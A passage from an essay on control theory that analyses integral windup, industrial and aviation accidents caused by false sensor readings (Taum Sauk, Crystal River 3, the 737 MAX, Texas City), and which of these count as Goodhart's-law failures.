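The second term is zero in normal operation. During saturation the applied throttle is smaller than the commanded one, so the term is negative and reduces I. The two terms balance when the command exceeds the limit by kᵢ·e/k_aw. With Åström and Murray's correction gain k_aw of 2, the command settles at 1.1 for a car held 2 m/s below its set speed. Without the correction, the command would be about 13 at the end of the minute. When Åström and Murray rerun the 6° hill with back-calculation, the large overshoot disappears. They warn against making k_aw too large, because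 measurement noise could then reset the integral unnecessarily.

Anti-windup can't make the engine stronger. The University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* shows with a simulated motor that the correction removes the overshoot and oscillation but not the slow response, which is a physical limit. The car in the example still climbs at 18 m/s, and it no longer recovers the lost 120 m, so it arrives six seconds late.

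Both methods need information that the speed error doesn't contain, because the same 2 m/s error can occur with the throttle half open or fully open. The controller needs either a measurement of the actuator's position or a model of its limits. Murray and Åström's notebook uses a model that limits the command to between 0 and 1 and treats the result as the applied throttle. If the throttle jammed at 0.8, this model would show no saturation until the command passed 1, and the integral could wind up before then. *PID Control* also notes the opposite danger, that a model with limits that are too tight leaves part of the actuator's range unused.

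### Whether windup is a proxy failure

With the undersized tyre, the measurement is wrong. The reading is 100 km/h but the car is doing 97, so the error signal is zero when it should be 3 km/h. On the long hill, the reading and the car's actual speed are both 18 m/s, and the error signal of 2 m/s is correct. The control law, however, relies on the false assumption that the engine carried out the command. Åström and Murray describe the same fault in more elaborate controllers, which use a model to estimate the state of the process. During saturation, they write, "the wrong information" reaches the estimator, because it receives the commanded input instead of the one the actuator delivered.

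The two failures therefore need different remedies. A perfect GPS signal would correct the tyre error, but the controller would still wind up just as badly on the hill. A sensor on the throttle would prevent that, though it wouldn't correct the tyre error. The failures also look different to the driver, since an accurate speedometer shows the overspeed that windup causes after the crest.

The first premise of the argument from thermostats is that the loop holds its measured variable at the setpoint while the target variable departs from its intended value. Windup doesn't fit this premise, because the measured variable departs from the setpoint too.

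Windup is still arguably a proxy failure. At a steady speed, the integral term equals the throttle the car needs to hold that speed. In the textbook model, it settles at 0.17 on level road, 0.69 on the 4° slope and 0.94 on the 6° slope, so an engineer could infer the gradient from it. On this view, the integral term is an implicit estimate of the load, and windup is an error in that estimate.

The mathematics supports that view. *Reinterpreting PID Controller From the Perspective of State Feedback and Lumped Disturbance* (Shi, 2024) splits a PID controller into a part that stabilises the process and an observer that estimates the combined disturbances so that the controller can cancel them. *Profile-Anchored Control* (2026) also builds a controller from a fixed rule and a disturbance observer, and finds that in a simple case it is a standard PID controller apart from an initial value.

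For the car, let w be the throttle needed to hold the current speed and ŵ the observer's estimate of it. The observer compares the commanded throttle with the acceleration that follows. If the car gains less speed than the command should have produced, the observer attributes the difference to load:

dŵ/dt = λ·(u_commanded − a/b − ŵ).

Here a is the car's acceleration, b is the acceleration that a unit of throttle produces, and λ sets how fast the estimate adapts. The real acceleration depends on the throttle actually applied, a = b·(u_applied − w). Substituting this gives

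dŵ/dt = λ·(w + (u_commanded − u_applied) − ŵ).

While the throttle follows the command, the middle term is zero and ŵ settles at w. When the throttle saturates, the undelivered part of the command enters the estimate as extra load. Because the command includes ŵ, a higher estimate raises the command, which raises the estimate again. After a minute on the long hill, ŵ is about 12, although the true load is 1. Back-calculation works because it gives the observer the applied throttle instead of the commanded one, so the middle term is zero and the estimate is right again.

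The integral term therefore stands in for the load and can stop matching it, but the load matters only as a means of getting the speed right. The driver doesn't want the load held at any particular value, and the controller has no setpoint for its load estimate, ŵ. In the tyre case, wheel rotation stands in for road speed, which the driver does want held. If a wrong load estimate were enough for proxy failure, "proxy failure" would cover any controller that computes with a mistaken internal quantity, including one whose speed measurement is perfect.

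## Accidents in which automatic control followed a false reading

A misplaced thermostat or an undersized tyre does little harm, and hardly anyone records it. When a control system in a large plant or an aircraft follows a false reading, investigators recover the logged readings, work out the true values, and publish both. Four such accidents show how far a reading can differ from the quantity people cared about, and in which cases the control action caused the difference.

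### Taum Sauk, 14 December 2005

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up a mountain. Its two pump-turbines usually fill the upper reservoir at night, and by day the water runs back down through them to generate up to 450 MW. No river feeds the upper reservoir, and in 2005 it had no spillway to carry away excess water, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps in time.

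A ring of dumped rock more than a mile long, topped by a concrete wall 10 ft high, held the water in. The builders set the top of the wall at 1,599 ft above sea level, but the rock beneath it settled unevenly by one to two feet. By 2004 the top of the lowest panel was at 1,597.0 ft.

After the accident, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked three independent engineers to find the cause. Their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), describes what was in effect a two-step on-off controller. The controller stopped the first pump when the measured level reached 1,592 ft and the second at 1,594 ft. If the reading had been accurate, the second pump would have stopped while the water was still 3 ft below the lowest panel.

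| | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| First pump stops (by the reading) | 1,592.0 |
| Highest reading on 14 December | 1,593.7 |
| Second pump stops (by the reading) | 1,594.0 |
| Top of the lowest wall panel | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
| Estimated actual water level at its peak | 1,597.7 |
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 |

The reading came from pressure sensors in a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope of the reservoir. Water pressure gives the depth of water above a sensor, h. The controller added that depth to the height at which the installers had placed the sensors, 1,500 ft:

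y = 1,500 + h.

If the sensors are really at height z, the water level is x = z + h, and the error in the reading is

y − x = 1,500 − z.

Sensors that move up by 4 ft make the reading 4 ft too low, even if they measure pressure accurately. Tests after the accident found a fault in one of the two sensors then in use, but in cold water that fault would have made the reading too high and stopped the pumps early.

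### How the sensors moved

Until 2004, the plant's level instruments were anchored to the concrete face of the reservoir. That autumn AmerenUE, the utility that owned the plant, covered the face with a plastic liner to stop leaks and chose not to pierce it with bolts. The new pipe lay on top of the liner, connected by fittings to two steel cables that were anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope.

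RIZZO, the engineering firm that investigated for AmerenUE, found that many of the fittings were turnbuckles, threaded connectors that can unscrew. They had no locking nuts, and several held by less than an inch of thread. The FERC staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) adds that clamps kept the pipe from sliding down the slope but that nothing similar kept it from sliding up.

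Once the fittings failed, the pipe could bow sideways. The sensors' cables were still fixed to a box on top of the wall, so when the pipe curved, each cable had to follow a longer route and its lower end moved up the slope. FERC calculated the effect of several possible curves. A bow of 17.25 ft over a 119 ft stretch lengthens the route by about 6.6 ft, which lifts the sensors by 4.0 ft on a slope that rises 1 ft for every 1.3 ft across. The extra length grows roughly with the square of the bow, so a 5 ft bow over 100 ft lifts the sensors by only 0.44 ft.

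The pumps probably supplied the force. Hendron and colleagues compared the readings with the plant's operation and found that in early December the readings were fairly steady while the plant was generating, idle or running one pump. They became erratic when the second pump started, and on most days they settled again once the water was higher. The erratic readings had begun in early August. Pumped water enters the reservoir in a strong flow about 125 ft from where the pipe lay, whereas water drains out much more smoothly.

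The second pump came on at 23:13 on 13 December. At that stage of filling, two pumps raised the water by about 10 ft an hour. For about twelve minutes, the reading stayed constant while the water rose about 2 ft. Hendron and colleagues attribute this to the sensors moving up as fast as the water.

FERC's staff examined the same minutes in finer detail and found that the reading dropped 1.5 ft between 23:20 and 23:21 and was then unsteady. They suggested that several turnbuckles might have come loose together. On either account, the reading dropped to about 2 ft below the actual water level and did not recover.

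Nobody saw the pipe move that night, so this is an inference from the log. Those twelve minutes also don't account for the whole error. The previous morning, a pressure gauge at the power plant, which was not used to stop the pumps, had already shown the water 4.2 ft higher than the reservoir sensors did. The error seems to have come and gone. FERC found that on 11 December the reading rose only 0.17 ft during 20 minutes of pumping that should have added nearly 3 ft, then jumped 1.4 ft in a minute. Hendron and colleagues think that the flow during generation, and perhaps the pipe's own weight, tended to straighten the pipe again. They still blame the pipe's last movement for the accident, because the reading had been as high on several earlier December days without a failure.

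As with the thermostat beside the radiator, the bias depended on the control action, but here it prolonged that action instead of cutting it short. Pumping lowered the reservoir's reading relative to the actual water level, so the pumps ran longer and had more time to move the sensors. If the sensors had kept rising with the water, the reading would never have reached the shutdown level. The pipe also stayed partly displaced after the pumps stopped, whereas a thermostat cools once the radiator does.

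### The last pump

At 04:39 on 14 December the controller stopped the first pump, at a reading of 1,591.6 ft. The second ran until 05:15, when an operator in a control centre at Bagnell Dam, a hydroelectric plant elsewhere in Missouri, stopped it by hand. The operator's instructions were to shut it down just before it would have stopped automatically. The reading was then 1,593.7 ft, but the water was actually at about 1,597.7 ft.

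An operator stopped the pumping, relying on the same false reading as the controller. Otherwise, the controller would have kept pumping until the reading rose another 0.3 ft. One pump took about 15 minutes to raise the level by a foot, so that would have taken at least four more minutes.

Investigators estimated the true peak from erosion marks along the wall, the other pressure gauge and the fact that the backup alarm did not sound. Most of their figures fall between 1,597.4 and 1,597.9 ft. At 1,597.7 ft, water would have flowed about 0.7 ft deep over the lowest panel. FERC calculated from the volume pumped that the overflow began around 04:55. Hendron and colleagues took the slower rise in the reading from about 05:07 as the sign that water was escaping.

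The falling water eroded the rock behind the wall, and a stretch roughly 700 ft wide gave way. More than five million cubic metres of water drained within about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of the superintendent of the state park below, but no one died.

### The backup that sat above the wall

AmerenUE had a second system for this situation. Two probes near the top of the reservoir were designed to complete an electrical circuit when water touched them, which would stop both pumps. The probes did not rely on the pressure sensors, so the movement of the pipe should not have affected them.

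The design put the probes at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 ft, and either could stop the pumps. False alarms led to changes. In December 2004 a contractor raised the probes and made the system wait until a probe had been wet for 60 seconds before it could stop the pumps. Two months later the same contractor changed the program so that both probes had to be wet. By the end of September 2005 the probes were at 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 ft. Hendron and colleagues could not establish when or why someone had raised them that far.

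The probes were 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall beside them, which was at 1,598.0 ft. But the tops of 33 other panels were lower than the upper probe, so water could spill over them without wetting that probe for a full minute. FERC estimates that if the lower probe alone had been enough to trigger a shutdown, with a ten-second delay, it would have prevented at least the last 3.6 inches of the rise, although the lowest panel would already have been under water. RIZZO concludes that the probes would probably have prevented the breach if they had stayed at their design heights.

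### What the staff knew

On 25 September 2005, wind from the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall, a sight one staff member compared to Niagara Falls. Two days later, when the controls showed a water level of 1,596 ft, employees climbed onto their vehicle to look over the wall and were surprised to find the water within four inches of the top. One of the three sensors disagreed with the other two, so they removed it from the average. They also added 0.4 ft to the reading.

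In the first week of October they found the reason, a pipe that had come loose and was bowing out, by about 3 ft on one account and at least 5 ft on another. They knew this made the reading too low, and on 7 October they lowered the shutdown level from 1,596 to 1,594 ft "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal message.

Two feet was a large allowance for the bow they had seen, since by FERC's geometry a 5 ft bow causes an error of less than half a foot. But the allowance treated the error as fixed, although the pipe was still loose and the pumps kept running. The new setting could absorb an error of 3 ft, the distance from 1,594 ft to the lowest panel, and by 14 December the error was about 4 ft. AmerenUE had the repair materials by 23 November but was having trouble booking a diver. Meanwhile, staff checked the water level by eye once a week.

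An earlier mistake had already reduced the margin by a foot. Before 2004, operators read the water level from a gauge fixed to the wall. The gauge sank as the wall settled, so when it showed 1,596 ft the water was actually at about 1,595 ft. Its reading stayed roughly right relative to the top of the wall, which had sunk too. The 2004 instruments measured true height above sea level, but the operators kept the figure of 1,596 ft. RIZZO points out that this raised the water by a foot and halved the space the designers had left below the top of the wall. The more accurate measurement made the reservoir less safe because the variable that needed controlling was the distance between the water and the lowest panel.

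### Crystal River 3: readings that stopped responding

The reading at Taum Sauk was too low, but it still rose with the water most of the time. On 26 February 1980, several readings at the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant in Florida stopped responding to conditions there at all.

The reactor heated water under high pressure. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive the turbine. An integrated control system used measured temperatures, flows and pressures to adjust the reactor's power, the feedwater and the turbine valves together. It had to balance the heat the reactor produced with the heat the steam generators removed.

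A short circuit cut off a 24-volt supply to some of a nuclear plant's instruments while the reactor was at full power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980) reports that signals then went to fixed values unrelated to the state of the plant, and that the control system acted on them.

| Signal | False value | Response of the control system |
|---|---|---|
| Average coolant temperature | 570 °F, too low | Withdrew control rods, and power rose to 103 percent |
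| Temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor | 570 °F, too low | Together with the false flow signal, cut feedwater almost to zero |
| Coolant flow | 40 million lb an hour in each loop, too low | As above |
| Steam pressure at the turbine | 900 psi, too high | Opened the turbine valves slightly |

Each response would have been correct if the readings had been true. A reactor should produce more heat when its coolant is too cool on average, and steam generators should receive less feedwater when too little hot water reaches them to boil much of it. Because the readings were false, the two corrections increased the supply of heat and removed almost everything that could absorb it. The pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose to 2,300 psi, and the reactor shut down automatically fourteen seconds after the fault.

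Unlike a biased reading, a frozen one doesn't change with the process. When the controller withdraws the rods, the measured temperature stays the same, so the error never shrinks and the controller keeps correcting until something else stops it. At Crystal River, the control system's own upper limit stopped the increase in power at 103 percent.

A short circuit, rather than the control action, caused the false readings. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC had required plants to install a meter showing how close the coolant was to boiling. Hanrahan (1980), in *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements*, traces the short circuit to a circuit card for this meter. A technician had fitted the card at a slight angle, apparently without being able to see the connector, and about two weeks later a pin touched a grounded bolt. Hanrahan, who directed the NRC's policy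 office, adds that the agency's hurried deadlines had left too little time for careful engineering.

Operators also limited the damage. The same power failure had opened a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system and disabled the circuit that should have closed it. The operators isolated the valve in about two and a half minutes. Hanrahan notes that the corresponding step at Three Mile Island took about two and a half hours.

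Emergency pumps then began forcing water into the system. The NRC notice estimates that about 70 percent of the affected instruments were dead or inaccurate, and it judges that the operators were right not to stop the pumps on such poor information. Because the pumps kept running, water filled the system and lifted a safety valve, and about 43,000 gallons (160,000 litres) spilled into the containment building. Power returned to the instruments after about 21 minutes.

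The NRC had recent warning of this type of fault. Three months earlier, a power loss at the Oconee 3 plant had also upset the control system and deprived operators of information, as the NRC described in *Loss of Non-Class-1-E Instrumentation and Control Power System Bus During Operation* (1979). The NRC later reported that when Crystal River lost power to another set of instruments in 1984, the operators immediately recognised the false readings and used the remaining set to control the plant.

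### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor of two

A flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a false reading in two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The measured variable was the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles. Boeing therefore added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high.

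The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. The 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, attributed this to a second-hand replacement part that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The error existed before MCAS acted, and MCAS did not increase it.

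In that respect the vane resembles a thermostat with a constant bias, but this loop could not settle in a safe state. The vane read 21 degrees too high, so its reading would have dropped below the threshold only at an angle at which the wings could not support the aircraft. The captain kept raising the nose with the trim switches on the control column. Each time, MCAS paused for five seconds and then, because the reading was still too high, pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea.

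On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left vane's signal jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right vane's was about 15. Ethiopia's final report attributed the jump to an electrical fault and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably struck the vane, but neither explanation involves MCAS.

Human decisions mattered at several points. Boeing let one sensor trigger MCAS, left the function out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would quickly recognise unwanted movement of the tail and switch off the electric motor that moved it. The NTSB found in 2019 that when Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, it did not include a failed angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off several other warnings at once.

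The assumption held on one flight, the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their written report did not mention switching it off. The Ethiopian pilots also switched it off, but by then the air loads on the tail were too high for them to turn the manual trim wheel. From the flight data, they appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time.

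### Texas City: operators in place of the loop

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. It also followed from a false level reading, but operators had taken over control from the automatic loop.

Operators were restarting a distillation tower about 170 ft tall. A transmitter near its base measured the liquid level over a span of only 5 ft, by sensing how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Within that span, a rising level covered more of the weight and increased the reading. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density.

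According to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report (2007), operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve was closed, and heated it as the start-up required. Hot liquid is less dense and gives less buoyancy, so the level reading slowly fell as the tower filled. Shortly after 1 p.m., the transmitter showed about 8 ft when the liquid was near 158 ft. The liquid soon overflowed into the pipework at the top and escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited.

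As at Taum Sauk, the control actions helped create the gap between the reading and the real level. Filling took the liquid above the transmitter's range, and heating then moved the reading in the wrong direction. Here, though, people chose the actions. They had reason to be wary of a low level, which could damage the furnace, and they routinely filled the tower above the instrument's range during start-ups. One high-level alarm had been on since the early morning, and a second, independent one failed to sound. The control room displays showed the flows into and out of the tower on separate screens, so nobody had a running total of the liquid inside. Some operators had worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

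An automatic level controller was available. The written procedure told operators to use it to run the outlet valve, with the level set to 50 percent of the transmitter's span, but they controlled the valve manually. The false reading was well above 50 percent even at its lowest, just before the explosion, so a working controller following it would have opened the valve and begun to drain the tower.

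## Which of these failures fall under Goodhart's law

The second premise of the argument from thermostats is that the cold room is a Goodhart-style failure. A lamp that happens to stand beside a thermostat, a heater that warms its own sensor and a pump that shifts its own level gauge all make the measured variable diverge from the target variable. But Goodhart's law covers only relationships that break down under control.

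### Goodhart's remark

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in other countries were also beginning to set targets for the quantity of money to help control inflation. Economists measure money in several ways, and Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, writes that each country tended to pick the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation.

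By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would probably have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the counts that had become targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart writes that this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

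Read literally, the remark requires an existing regularity and an attempt at control that breaks it. It doesn't mention people, although the monetary case involved many. Goodhart explains that those subject to a new control usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities may change their own behaviour so they can claim success. Nothing in a heated room has either incentive. Someone who reserves the law for cases like Goodhart's can therefore reject the second premise, but most later writers on the subject use the term more widely.

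### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, admit that their categories don't match the subject of the original discussion. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation "causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. A thermostat optimises in this sense if we take the proxy to be how close the reading is to the setpoint, because integral action brings the difference between them to zero, which is the best possible score.

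The *regressional* variant arises because anyone who selects high values of an inexact proxy also selects for positive errors. Suppose the rooms of a large hotel average 18 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their thermometers have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The rooms whose thermometers read 21 °C will average only 20.4 °C, because readings that high tend to include positive errors. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

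In the *extremal* variant, pressure on the proxy takes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this variant to extrapolating beyond the data, and says that a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation, then fail under strong optimisation with little or no warning.

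The *causal* variant occurs when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. If someone picks a windmill site by its measured wind speed and then builds many windmills there, the windmills slow the wind and the earlier measurements no longer hold.

In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different goals breaks the relationship. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

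Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent. In the others, a single regulator acts on a system that may be entirely passive. However, Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to a goal that the optimiser "intends", and in a heated room only the household intends anything. Their scheme may therefore not cover failures in which nobody has a goal.

### What control has to change

The phrase "statistical relationship" can't simply mean correlation, because a good thermostat destroys the correlation between its reading and the room. Suppose the weather would shift an uncontrolled room by a different amount each day, with a standard deviation σ_d of 5 °C. The sensor has a small error that also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation σₙ of 0.5 °C. If the heater stays at its base output, the reading follows the room closely and the correlation between them is 0.995. With proportional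 control, the equations derived earlier are

x − r = S·d − T·n and y − r = S·(d + n).

If the weather and the sensor error are independent, the covariance of x and y is

S²·σ_d² − S·T·σₙ².

T divided by S is the loop gain L, so the covariance is zero when L equals σ_d²/σₙ², which is 100 here, and negative at any higher gain. Although the correlation vanishes at a gain of 100, the household has a far steadier room, with a temperature standard deviation of about 0.5 °C instead of 5 °C.

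*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "benign" for a similar outcome, in which the proxy's correlation with the goal fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. A loop that works this well isn't a failure, so premise 2 needs a stricter test. A suitable one is whether steering on the reading changes the gap between the reading and the target variable. In the steady room, the gap is n whether or not the thermostat controls the heating.

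The same test explains why a feedback loop mostly avoids the regressional variant. If each hotel room had a heater and a controller with integral action that brought its thermometer reading to 21 °C, the rooms would average 21 °C, not 20.4 °C. The controllers change the room temperatures without changing the thermometers' errors, whereas someone who selects rooms with high readings also selects for thermometers that read too high.

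### Sorting the cases

| Case | Does steering on the reading change the gap? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp beside a thermostat | No | Not a Goodhart effect |
| Ageing thermistor or undersized tyre | No | Not a Goodhart effect |
| Crystal River 3 and the 737 MAX | No, other faults caused it | Not a Goodhart effect |
| Heater that warms its own sensor | Yes, the gap grows with the heat | Causal |
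| Taum Sauk | Yes, pumping probably moved the sensors | Causal |
| Level gauge driven past its range | Yes, above a certain level | Extremal |
| Tenant who cools the thermostat | Yes, through another person | Adversarial |
| Integral windup | No, the reading is accurate | Not a Goodhart effect |

A lamp that warms a thermostat by 3 °C makes it read three degrees above the room whether or not the thermostat controls the heating. Because this regularity survives control, the household can correct for it by setting the thermostat to 24 °C. Ordinary drift is similar, except that the correction has to grow over the years. Feedback is part of the reason the room is cold in these cases, since a thermometer that controlled nothing would do no harm. But the reading was already off, and control doesn't alter its relationship to the room temperature.

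The heater that warms its own sensor is different. In the earlier example, full power warmed the room by 25 °C and the sensor by a further 5 °C. If the heater is stuck at a third of its power, the sensor reads 1.7 °C above the room temperature, whatever the temperature outside. A household could discover this with a second thermometer and subtract 1.7 °C from the reading. That correction stops being reliable once a controller varies the heater to hold the reading at 21 °C, because the gap then depends on the outdoor temperature. It is 1.7 °C when it is 11 °C outside, but 4.2 °C when it is −4 °C outside. As in Goodhart's law, an observed regularity has collapsed under pressure for control purposes, although no one in the house has changed their behaviour.

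Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant further, and the heater comes closest to what they call *metric manipulation*, in which the regulator changes the proxy directly. In their example, a teacher alters students' grades, which does nothing for learning. Of every six degrees the heater adds to the reading, only one is added directly, without warming the room, while the other five come from warming it.

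A formula can describe an effect of this variant whether or not the system contains an agent. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who scores an agent's reports. It derives exactly how far the agent's behaviour shifts in response to the scoring rule, and calls the result "a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart". The corresponding formula for the heater gives the shortfall as a·(r − T_out)/(k + a), which contains only the outdoor temperature, the setpoint and two physical constants.

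This can happen even when the thermostat is not near a radiator. If the heating at full power warms the thermostat's room by k₁ degrees and the bedroom by only k₂, the gap between the two rooms is (k₁ − k₂)·u, which again grows with the heater's output u. The Italian flat with its thermostat in the kitchen may therefore be partly a causal case, but cooking also warms the kitchen, whether or not the boiler is on.

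The heat anticipator, the small resistor in older thermostats, suggests that a Goodhart effect need not be an error. Its designers knew that it would make the room cooler in cold weather, and they accepted this to stop the temperature swinging. This supports Manheim's paper with Garrabrant, which says that the causal variant requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong idea of how the variables are related. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, however, Manheim writes that this variant is "always a mistake of understanding".

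At Taum Sauk, the utility used a water-level reading to control the reservoir, and the pumping meant to raise that reading probably also dragged the sensors up the slope. If so, the case is causal. The sensor movement during pumping is inferred from the plant's logs. The loose fittings were necessary for the failure, but they alone would not have made the gap between the measured and actual levels grow during pumping.

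A sensor operating outside its working range gives an extremal case. Suppose a tank gauge is accurate up to 5 m and reads 5 m at every higher level. Operators hold the level at 3 or 4 m for years and find nothing wrong. If they then set the controller to 5.1 m, the measured error never reaches zero, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The transmitter at Texas City failed in a similar way once the liquid had risen past its span. Its fault was also extremal, but nobody was filling the tower to reach a chosen reading on that transmitter, so controlling the proxy did not drive the liquid out of range.

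An adversarial case can have the same physics as the lamp. A tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows might hang a cold pack over the thermostat to make it read 3 °C too low. The bias is constant and the controller doesn't produce it. But unlike the lamp's bias, this one exists because the thermometer controls the heating, since the tenant would otherwise have no reason to cool it.

Integral windup is not a case of Goodhart's law, because the speed reading matches the car's speed throughout. The controller's implicit estimate of the load becomes wrong, but nothing steers that estimate towards a setpoint.

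### What plays the part of the agent

John and colleagues also require that optimisation make the proxy worse, but they describe the system in more detail. A *regulator* gives feedback to bring about a state, which is its *goal*. The *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on. The *proxy* is something measurable about each agent that the regulator treats as a stand-in for the goal. For example, in Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government wanted fewer rats and paid residents for rat tails. People delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the streets and some residents bred rats for the bounty.

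On this account, pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. The feedback must reward or select agents with more of the proxy, and the proxy must have several causes that are partly independent of the goal. Some actions then serve only the goal, some produce only the proxy, and some do both. Feedback tends to shift agents towards the actions that produce the proxy with the least effort, and those often do nothing for the goal.

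None of this requires intention or awareness. In the paper's account of addiction, the regulator is the brain's system for ranking possible behaviours, and the agents are neural representations that compete for limited resources such as attention. An addictive drug directly strengthens the representations of drug use, whether or not drug use benefits the person. The process then favours these representations, even though they can't plan. An agent in this broad sense only needs more than one way of producing the proxy.

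In a heated room, the heater is the best candidate for Goodhart's law. The controller adjusts the heater, which raises the reading both by warming the room's air and by warming the sensor directly. The feedback can't change the balance between these two routes. Five sixths of the heater's effect on the reading comes through the room at both low and full power. In cold weather, the gap between the reading and the room temperature grows because the heater gives off more heat, but the proportions stay the same. The shift towards easier ways of producing the proxy, which is central to what John and colleagues describe, therefore doesn't occur.

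A small addition would supply it. Suppose the room has two radiators, one near the thermostat and one at the far end, and each warms the room by 8 °C per kilowatt. The near one raises the reading by 10 °C per kilowatt and the far one by 7 °C. It is 5 °C outside and the setpoint is 21 °C. If the radiators share the power equally, they need 1.88 kW in total and the room is at 20.1 °C. If a device then gradually moves power to whichever radiator raises the reading more per kilowatt, the near radiator ends up with all the power. The reading stays at 21 °C, but the room cools to 17.8 °C on 1.6 kW. Feedback now allocates power according to the proxy, and the radiators differ in how they produce it, so both conditions hold even though nothing in the room is aware of anything.

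Taum Sauk fits this account less well than the single heater does. The pumps' side effect made the reading harder to raise, so no part of the system was using a shortcut to produce it.

### The objection from adaptive control

A commentary by Pernu, published alongside John and colleagues' article, defines proxy failure more narrowly. It proposes treating proxy failure as a feature of *adaptive control*, the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as conditions change. In this account, a signal informs a controller about a target system. A signal that is merely wrong is a signal failure. Proxy failure occurs only if the target system "hacks" the proxy, so that the signal comes to serve the target's own state. It therefore requires two adaptive systems, each adjusting to the other.

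By that standard, an ordinary thermostat can't exhibit proxy failure, because its gains are fixed and a room doesn't adjust itself for its own benefit. The distinction between a wrong signal and a proxy failure is sound, and it agrees with the conclusion about the lamp. The requirement of two adaptive systems is harder to defend. Pernu reasons that in proxy failure the controller's actions change the target system, and concludes that the two are coupled adaptive systems. But pumping moved the pipe at Taum Sauk, and the pipe was not adaptive. A control action can therefore make a proxy worse by moving a passive object.

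In their response, John and colleagues welcome the control-theoretic approach and say they also think in terms of nested hierarchies of control systems. One of Pernu's aims was to remove human-like language, but they doubt the approach does this, because an adaptive controller's target state is itself a kind of goal. They also reject the suggestion that whether something has failed always depends on the larger system. They point out that a company that profits from addictive products may be succeeding at the higher level while its customers are worse off.

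On signal failure, they accept Pernu's description as a summary of their original definition, which they now call *closed* proxy failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse. They add a second category, *open* proxy failure, for proxies that were poor from the start, because several other commentators had applied the term to those.

The wider definition makes premise 2 easy to satisfy but uninteresting. The lamp, the drifting thermistor and the undersized tyre all become open proxy failures without an agent, but so does every other inaccurate instrument, and nobody who holds that Goodhart's law needs an agent has denied that instruments can be inaccurate. The argument needs a closed failure to count against that view. The two radiators provide one. The single heater does too, if a closed failure requires only that the control action widen the gap, not that it also favour one way of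 producing the proxy over another.

### When more control makes things worse

John and colleagues say that relying more heavily on the proxy may still help to achieve the goal in an open failure, but will tend to make matters worse in a closed one. The heater that warms its own sensor is an exception, a closed failure in which relying more on the reading helps. Suppose a household sets the thermostat to 24.2 °C, which brings the room to 21 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and the outside temperature then falls to −4 °C. If the heater ignores the reading and keeps its output unchanged, the room cools by 9 °C. A proportional controller with a loop gain of 4 limits the drop to 2.8 °C, a gain of 19 limits it to 1.8 °C, and integral action limits it to 1.5 °C. Responding more strongly to the reading always reduces the drop, but never to less than 1.5 °C.

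Formal work on Goodhart's law has terms for this difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ,

M = G + ξ,

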